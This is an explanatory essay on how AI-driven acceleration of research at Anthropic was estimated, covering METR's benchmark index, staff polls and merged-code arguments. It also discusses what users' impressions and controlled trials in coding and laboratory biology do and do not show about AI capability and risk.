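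A post by wunan on the forum LessWrong quotes a comment on one Anthropic system card, in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. A few large answers can raise the mean this far above the median. If five people answer 1.5x, 2x, 2x, 2x and 10x, the median is 2x and the mean is 3.5x. METR's first trial is no basis for correcting other people's answers, though one reader didn't believe the estimates because of it.

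In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic combined a staff survey with internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR's reviewers doubted that such survey answers are well calibrated and criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. They also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. Asking staff whether AI could replace a researcher wouldn't reveal this speedup, because they could all truthfully answer no even if AI had tripled their speed.

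Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview increased their output about 4x. Anthropic called this "consistent with our own internal experience of the model", as Redwood Research quotes it, but judged its overall acceleration to be well short of 2x. The system card attributed the difference to AI mostly speeding up engineering and helping less with research judgement. Anthropic therefore did not conclude that it had crossed its threshold.

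Greenblatt considered the 4x figure itself very unlikely to be literally true. It would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as making every technical employee four times as fast at all their work, including meetings, thinking and writing. Some staff may have meant something narrower, such as their speed on the tasks they use AI for.

OpenAI's published figures don't allow a direct comparison. The company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, which doesn't measure speed, and it has released data on how its agents perform on real internal tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from these data that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. But task length doesn't measure how much faster people work with agents, since an agent that often fails at long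 tasks can still save a researcher time on short ones.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, gives an outside estimate of Anthropic's pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

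METR interviewed about 15 employees and received benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staff numbers, merged code and spending on agents. It also saw internal surveys in which teams estimated their own gains. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions affected its findings, but not what was redacted. It acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development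 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup could help other companies accelerate too.

The staff estimates came partly from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, where people voted with emoji. On average, staff said Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. This was double the figure they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

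Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because an individual's gain is not the same as the company's acceleration. The keenest users may also be more likely to respond. The claim that the new model doubled the gain from Mythos 5 would be easier to test than the 12x figure. Anthropic could randomly assign staff one model or the other for the same task, as METR did with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 in its fixed-task pilot.

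METR's main public evidence is instead a benchmark index. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, and Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Brinsa reports that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause, and that Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1x to 1.9x, AI alone contributes a speedup of about 1.7x. Anthropic's threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, so 1.7x is the more relevant figure.

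### How 12x and 1.9x could both be right

Suppose AI makes part of the research process 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. With s as the share of the original time that the faster part took, the formula for uplift on old tasks becomes:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ 12)

This gives 1.9x when s is about 52%. A process that took 100 days would now take 48 days for the unchanged part and just over four for the rest. The 52% is the share that would make both figures true in this simple model, not a measurement of Anthropic's research.

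| Speedup of the 52% | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 6x | 1.76x |
| 12x | 1.90x |
| Unlimited | 2.07x |

Staff could therefore correctly report that their gain had doubled from 6x to 12x while the company's pace rose by only 8%. In Brinsa's example, research might be held back because an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up still has to wait for a training run, or because ten quick experiments produce nothing worth keeping.

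Task substitution could produce the same two figures. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Suppose a researcher spends half her day on such experiments, which AI makes 23 times as fast, and the other half on work that AI doesn't speed up. Her uplift on new tasks is 0.5 × 23 + 0.5, or 12x. If she also spent half her day on experiments before she had AI, her uplift on old tasks is only 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 23 + 0.5), or 1.9x. The value of her work has probably risen by a factor between these two, depending on how useful the extra experiments are.

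The two figures also have different baselines. Staff compared their productivity with AI to what it would have been without it. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, when staff already had AI tools. If those tools had made progress 1.2 times as fast, the recent pace would be about 2.3 times what it would have been without AI (1.9 × 1.2), assuming nothing else had changed.

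Benchmark progress doesn't rise in proportion to research output. METR notes that a large acceleration would be surprising because of diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably to produce one. For example, staff might complete three times as much research but improve their models only twice as fast.

How much the company gains when its staff speed up is itself in dispute. Greenblatt has suggested, according to Kwa, that the overall speedup is roughly:

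(speedup of labour)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With no change in compute, staff would need to work 3.5 times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic's own estimate for Mythos Preview implies that they would need to work around 40 times as fast. The table applies both estimates to the staff polls. The formula for Anthropic's estimate is assumed to have the same form as the first, with the exponent chosen so that a 40x staff speedup doubles overall progress.

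| Staff estimate | Overall speedup by Greenblatt's formula | Overall speedup if doubling takes 40x |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.3x |
| 12x | 3.9x | 1.6x |

If the staff estimates for Mythos Preview were right, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by Greenblatt's formula but was far from it by its own calculation. METR's 1.9x falls between the results that the two methods give for 12x. A better poll wouldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the answer depends as much on the conversion method as on what staff report.

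This shows only that the 12x figure could be true. Staff could also be overestimating their gain several times over, and the 1.9x figure is not evidence against that.

### Kwa's estimate from merged code

Kwa's estimate of researchers' output doesn't use the staff polls. It starts from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day. The simplest version assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else:

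increase in output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

This gives 8^0.5, or 2.83x. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. Output more than doubles only if the share is above one third, since 8^(1/3) is 2. At a quarter, the increase would be 1.7x.

The formula also assumes that researchers still spend the same share of their time coding, so Kwa checked what happens if that share changes. If more code is of little use without more of other work, researchers will have moved time away from coding. They could then have produced eight times the code only if AI made coding about 23 times as fast, and their output would be 2.75 times as high. If code can easily replace other work, they will have moved almost all their time into coding. A coding speedup of 4.2x would then be enough to produce that much code, and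 their output would be 3.07 times as high. The estimate hardly changes because the larger the coding speedup is, the less time researchers spend coding.

It falls somewhat if AI helps less with important code. When Kwa assumed this, the increase in output was between 2.3x and 2.7x.

The estimated rise in researchers' output would be smaller still if the new code is less useful than the old. Kwa's rough central estimate is that code in METR's first trial was about 1.83 times as long when AI was allowed. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful code per person has increased 4.4x instead of 8x, and researchers' output has risen by 1.84x to 2.08x. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise, because code per person was 2.5 times its earlier level in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and later rose to 5.8 and then 8 times that level.

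Researchers may also write code they hardly need. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to visualise how a project's tasks depend on each other, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. A reader of Kwa's note on LessWrong described a similar problem in product work, where AI let people test more ideas but they found good ones about as often as before. Researchers may also spend too much time coding because AI has made it more fun.

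After considering these objections, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5x, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. By Greenblatt's formula, the simple estimate of 2.83x would make Anthropic's overall progress 1.77 times as fast, close to the 1.7x that METR's figures imply for AI's contribution. The agreement is encouraging but could easily be a coincidence, since the two calculations rely on guesses and cover different months.

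Kwa also warns that Anthropic's threshold could miss a large acceleration because it excludes gains from added compute. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, progress would be about five times as fast by the time AI's contribution reached 2x.

### Is 1.9x too high?

Brinsa explains that the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of models or assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. The data therefore don't rule out a very small acceleration.

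Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later growth look too fast. For example, if Anthropic's earlier progress was 36% faster than the scores suggest, the 1.9x estimate would fall to 1.4x. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the combined estimate a worse guide to Anthropic's progress. METR also thinks Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

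AECI favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so its growth may exaggerate progress on open-ended work. Naam makes a similar criticism of benchmark trends in general, but mostly uses data from OpenAI and Google rather than Anthropic. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) shares the doubt about complex work but still considers METR's central finding significant.

There are also good reasons to take the figure seriously. Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress, but Zvi thinks the newer unreleased models rule this out. METR concludes more cautiously that they make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. METR also had evidence that Anthropic redacted, and most of its team concluded that the company's pace had roughly doubled. The 1.9x could even be too low, because some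 growth rates may have risen again recently and AECI has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

Anthropic's own estimates are not far from METR's:

| Source | Anthropic's acceleration |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview system card, April 2026 | Well short of 2x from AI |
| Public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2x |
| Private version of the same report | Just below 2x, possibly above it |
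| Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5x |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7x |
| METR's main benchmark estimate, November 2026 | 1.9x |

The rows don't show a clear trend because the methods differ. For example, METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The estimates also aren't independent, since METR relied on Anthropic's data. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

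The public version of the August report put the speedup below the 2x threshold. In the private version, Anthropic said its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that it was plausible the speedup had exceeded 2x. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

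METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". No measurement described here is precise enough to distinguish 1.97x from 2x, so if a policy treats them differently, whoever chooses the measurement method effectively decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

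## What user impressions show about capability and risk

People also judge what AI systems can do, and how dangerous they might be, by whether the systems help with their own work. A developer who gets nothing useful from a coding agent may conclude that warnings about AI are exaggerated, while a colleague who uses one to finish a week's work in an afternoon may conclude that AI is about to transform the whole field. Either can be right about how much AI helps with her own work and still be wrong about its capabilities and risks in general.

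### From "it doesn't help me" to "the risk is low"

The sceptical argument goes from "AI doesn't help me" to "AI doesn't help people in general", then to "AI systems aren't capable", and finally to "the risk from AI is low".

Someone who says that AI doesn't help her may have underestimated how much time it saves her, as the programmers in the 2022 Copilot trial did. Even if she is right, her work may be unusual. A maintainer who has known a codebase for five years can't tell from her own experience how much AI would help a newcomer.

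A system's usefulness to one person also doesn't measure what it can do at its best. Suppose a lawyer can write a contract in 30 minutes. An AI system drafts an equally good one in a minute, but she needs 30 minutes to check it. The system saves her no time, even though it can write the contract as well as she can.

A user may also be judging an old model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem that volunteers had already worked on for almost two years. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, but the later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved genuine improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. A researcher who had tried only GPT-5 would have been right that it didn't help, but wrong to assume that later models wouldn't either. Even someone who always uses the newest public model may underestimate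 what AI can do, because AI companies have more powerful unreleased models, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in a comment quoted by Zvi.

An ordinary user's disappointment with an AI system is weak evidence about its risk, because that risk depends largely on what skilled and determined people could do with the system and on what it could do with little human direction.

### Did METR's slowdown show that AI had stalled?

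Some people made a similar argument from METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down even though they thought it had helped. A programmer who blogs as lmorchard saw plenty of "I told you so" reactions, but found that the result contradicted their own month of AI-assisted coding. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus, in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, called the gap between expected and actual gains a cause for reevaluation. He also quoted METR's view that the slowdown didn't reflect a fundamental limit on what models can do.

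The trial measured the effect of only one generation of AI tools, so the slowdown couldn't have shown that newer systems had stopped improving on older ones. Becker and colleagues treated the result as some evidence that AI is less capable in real work than its benchmark scores suggest, but they also thought that the same kind of developers might soon work significantly faster with AI. When METR published the result, it was worried that AI was advancing quickly and that humanity was unprepared for highly capable systems.

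METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) helps explain how a model could do well on tests and still slow experts down. METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the trial's repositories to complete alone. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. METR checked the agent's code with tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions and that the agent hadn't seen. The code passed 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and judged none ready to merge.

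Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar errors. One solution, for cutting up text that contains emoji, worked the same way as the human version, but it was longer, made unnecessary checks and did not use a function the project already had.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four test-passing solutions mergeable, and 42 minutes across all 15. The maintainers had needed 78 minutes, which suggests that the agent saves time, though METR calls its estimates very rough. They may also be too low for ordinary work, because METR's reviewers could compare each solution with the finished human one. A developer at work has to find the faults without that help, and also has to spend time instructing the agent.

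METR also compared the 38% with the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour, so a 38% success rate on slightly longer tasks is close to what one would expect. The model could do the core of the work about as well as METR's capability tests had suggested, but it was less useful than this implies because the maintainers also needed tests, documentation and a consistent style. Someone who needs a program to work only once, for example to break into a computer, can do without most of these.

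METR (2026) repeated the comparison with outside reviewers and more patches. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The patches came from five models and addressed issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. These tasks were much smaller than the earlier ones. Human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 before.

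The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human-written patches, even though their projects had accepted all of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would still reject about half of the AI patches that had passed the automated tests. METR doesn't consider this a fundamental limit on the models, because the agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

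Automated tests can also make AI look worse than it is. OpenAI warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers write them to check one particular change and the tests may reject other valid solutions. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed patches that the tests had rejected for 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue.

Later measurements are strong evidence against a stall. Of the 95 issues in METR's study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, passed the automated tests on 30, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released about 15 months later, passed on 63. Maintainers also accepted more of the newer models' patches, though there is weak evidence that acceptance rose more slowly than test scores. METR later estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which is further evidence against a stall. METR's 2025 trial took place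 during the slower period before that increase, so capabilities were already growing when AI slowed the trial's developers down.

In a discussion on Transformer, a news site about AI, one critic says that METR's time-horizon graph shouldn't change anyone's mind at all. The critic expects that the people whose working times METR used would have been faster with different incentives. If they all took twice as long as necessary, every model's horizon would be half as long as METR reports, but the rate of growth would be the same. The measured rate would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks. The patch counts above don't depend on anyone's working time.

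### What the biology trial can and can't rule out

The trial by Hong and colleagues involved laboratory work that could be misused to cause harm. Between June and August 2025, the 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked without instructors on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, though none involved a dangerous virus. The half with access to language models could use the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off.

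Among people with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. Each ratio in the table is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so a ratio above 1 means people did better with AI.

| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence of three tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
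| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these results clearly shows that AI helped or hurt. Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison. People with models did tend to get further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

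Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had the models became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those without the models became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The two groups also reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the users' disappointment to the models' limitations rather than the difficulty of the work.

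These ratings show that people can benefit from AI and still be disappointed in it. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average than people without them, even as their faith in AI declined. A novice who had struggled for eight weeks with a model couldn't know how much longer the work would have taken without it. The ratings can't be used to measure a perception gap, because they aren't on the same scale as the success rates.

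The main result does not show that the models were safe, because the trial was too small to rule out a large increase in the success rate. The upper end of the interval is a 2.62-fold increase, which would raise a rate of 6.6% to about 17%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6%. If none of the 77 people with models had succeeded, a true success rate of nearly 4% would still have been plausible. A tool that works 4% of the time is a poor product, but it could be dangerous if thousands of people tried to misuse it.

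A more precise trial of the same people would still miss much of the risk. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image to one. A trained biologist might ask better questions and notice wrong answers, and newer models and specialised tools might help more. For reasons like these, Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. In other ways, the trial was easier than real misuse, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the steps into one continuous project.

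### From "ten times faster" to "transforming the field"

Someone who says that AI makes her ten times faster may have misjudged how long her work takes, or may be thinking only of the task where AI helps most. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI doesn't speed up the rest, coding ten times as fast makes her only 1.8 times as fast overall. If one in ten researchers gains this much and the others gain nothing, the field's total output rises by 8%.

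Widespread adoption doesn't guarantee a large effect either. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the rate at which companies completed tasks after adopting coding agents, and couldn't link AI use to significant changes in employment. UA.News reports that 95% of the companies in their data had introduced such agents, but that these accounted for only 10.8% of requests to merge code.

AI can make real progress on a research problem and still cost more than people do. In the training-speed test, METR estimated that human experts spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement, a figure it considers very uncertain. On that estimate, even the best agent was cheaper than the experts only for budgets up to about $3,300, according to The Decoder. On larger budgets, the experts would have achieved a larger improvement.

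But a field can be changing quickly even if its members overestimate their own gains. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 12x, which may be too high, but METR still found that the company's progress had sped up. Infobae reports that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, and that METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months. METR wasn't confident of this, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times. The speedup it found was also at a single company with models that nobody else could use, so it doesn't show that the rest of the field has sped up as much.

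An exaggerated report can still contain a true and important claim about capability. If an agent does in an hour a job that takes an expert ten, it can do that job, even if it fails on other attempts or saves the expert little time over the whole month. A risk assessor who hears such a report should therefore check the work. In the training-speed test, for example, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed at first to have made progress, but their gains turned out to be random noise.

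### What impressions reveal

Users notice problems that researchers haven't thought to measure. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes checking social media while waiting for AI and staying there long after it had finished, though less often during the trial. The participant later discovered that Cursor could ring a bell when the AI was done, and expected this to recover much of the lost time. The participant also kept correcting small violations of coding conventions, many of which a stored instruction could prevent. Researchers couldn't have identified either remedy from the trial's average alone.

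Users also find benefits that a trial of time savings would miss. One reader of Marcus's post, an engineer with little recent coding experience, valued AI because it made the work possible. Researchers can't calculate a time saving for someone who would never have finished without AI. In Hong and colleagues' biology trial, the preference for YouTube was a useful clue to what the models lacked, because novices may learn hand skills more easily from a demonstration than from text.

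Impressions can also reveal a change before researchers have time to measure it. The blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* calls the difference between the tools in METR's first trial and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 "night and day", and the increase in productivity "pretty significant". METR also thought that developers were gaining more, but called its own data very weak evidence of how much. Users may have been right that the tools had improved a lot, but their impressions couldn't establish how much time the new tools saved. Reports like these are a good reason to rerun an old test with the new tools.

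### Matching claims to evidence

The table shows what would support each kind of claim, along with weaker evidence that people might offer instead.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves me time | My recorded times on similar tasks, with chance deciding when I use AI | My own estimate |
| AI saves time in this occupation | A randomized trial with typical workers, typical tasks and current tools | A trial of one unusual group |
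| AI's work is ready to use | Blind review by the people who would have to accept it | Automated tests |
| A system can do this task | A success that someone else has checked, and the success rate over many attempts | A user's report of a success |
| A system can't do this task | Repeated failures with the newest model, skilled users and plenty of time and money | One user's failure |
| AI has stalled | The same tests on successive models, with no improvement | One disappointing trial |
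| AI barely helps novices do something dangerous | A trial precise enough to rule out a worrying benefit, repeated as models improve | A result that isn't statistically significant |
| The risk from a system is low | Tests of what the system can do at its best, alone and with skilled users, and of any safeguards | Little benefit to ordinary users |
| AI is transforming a field | Finished work or progress across the field, compared with the earlier trend after allowing for other causes | Individuals' estimates of their own speed |
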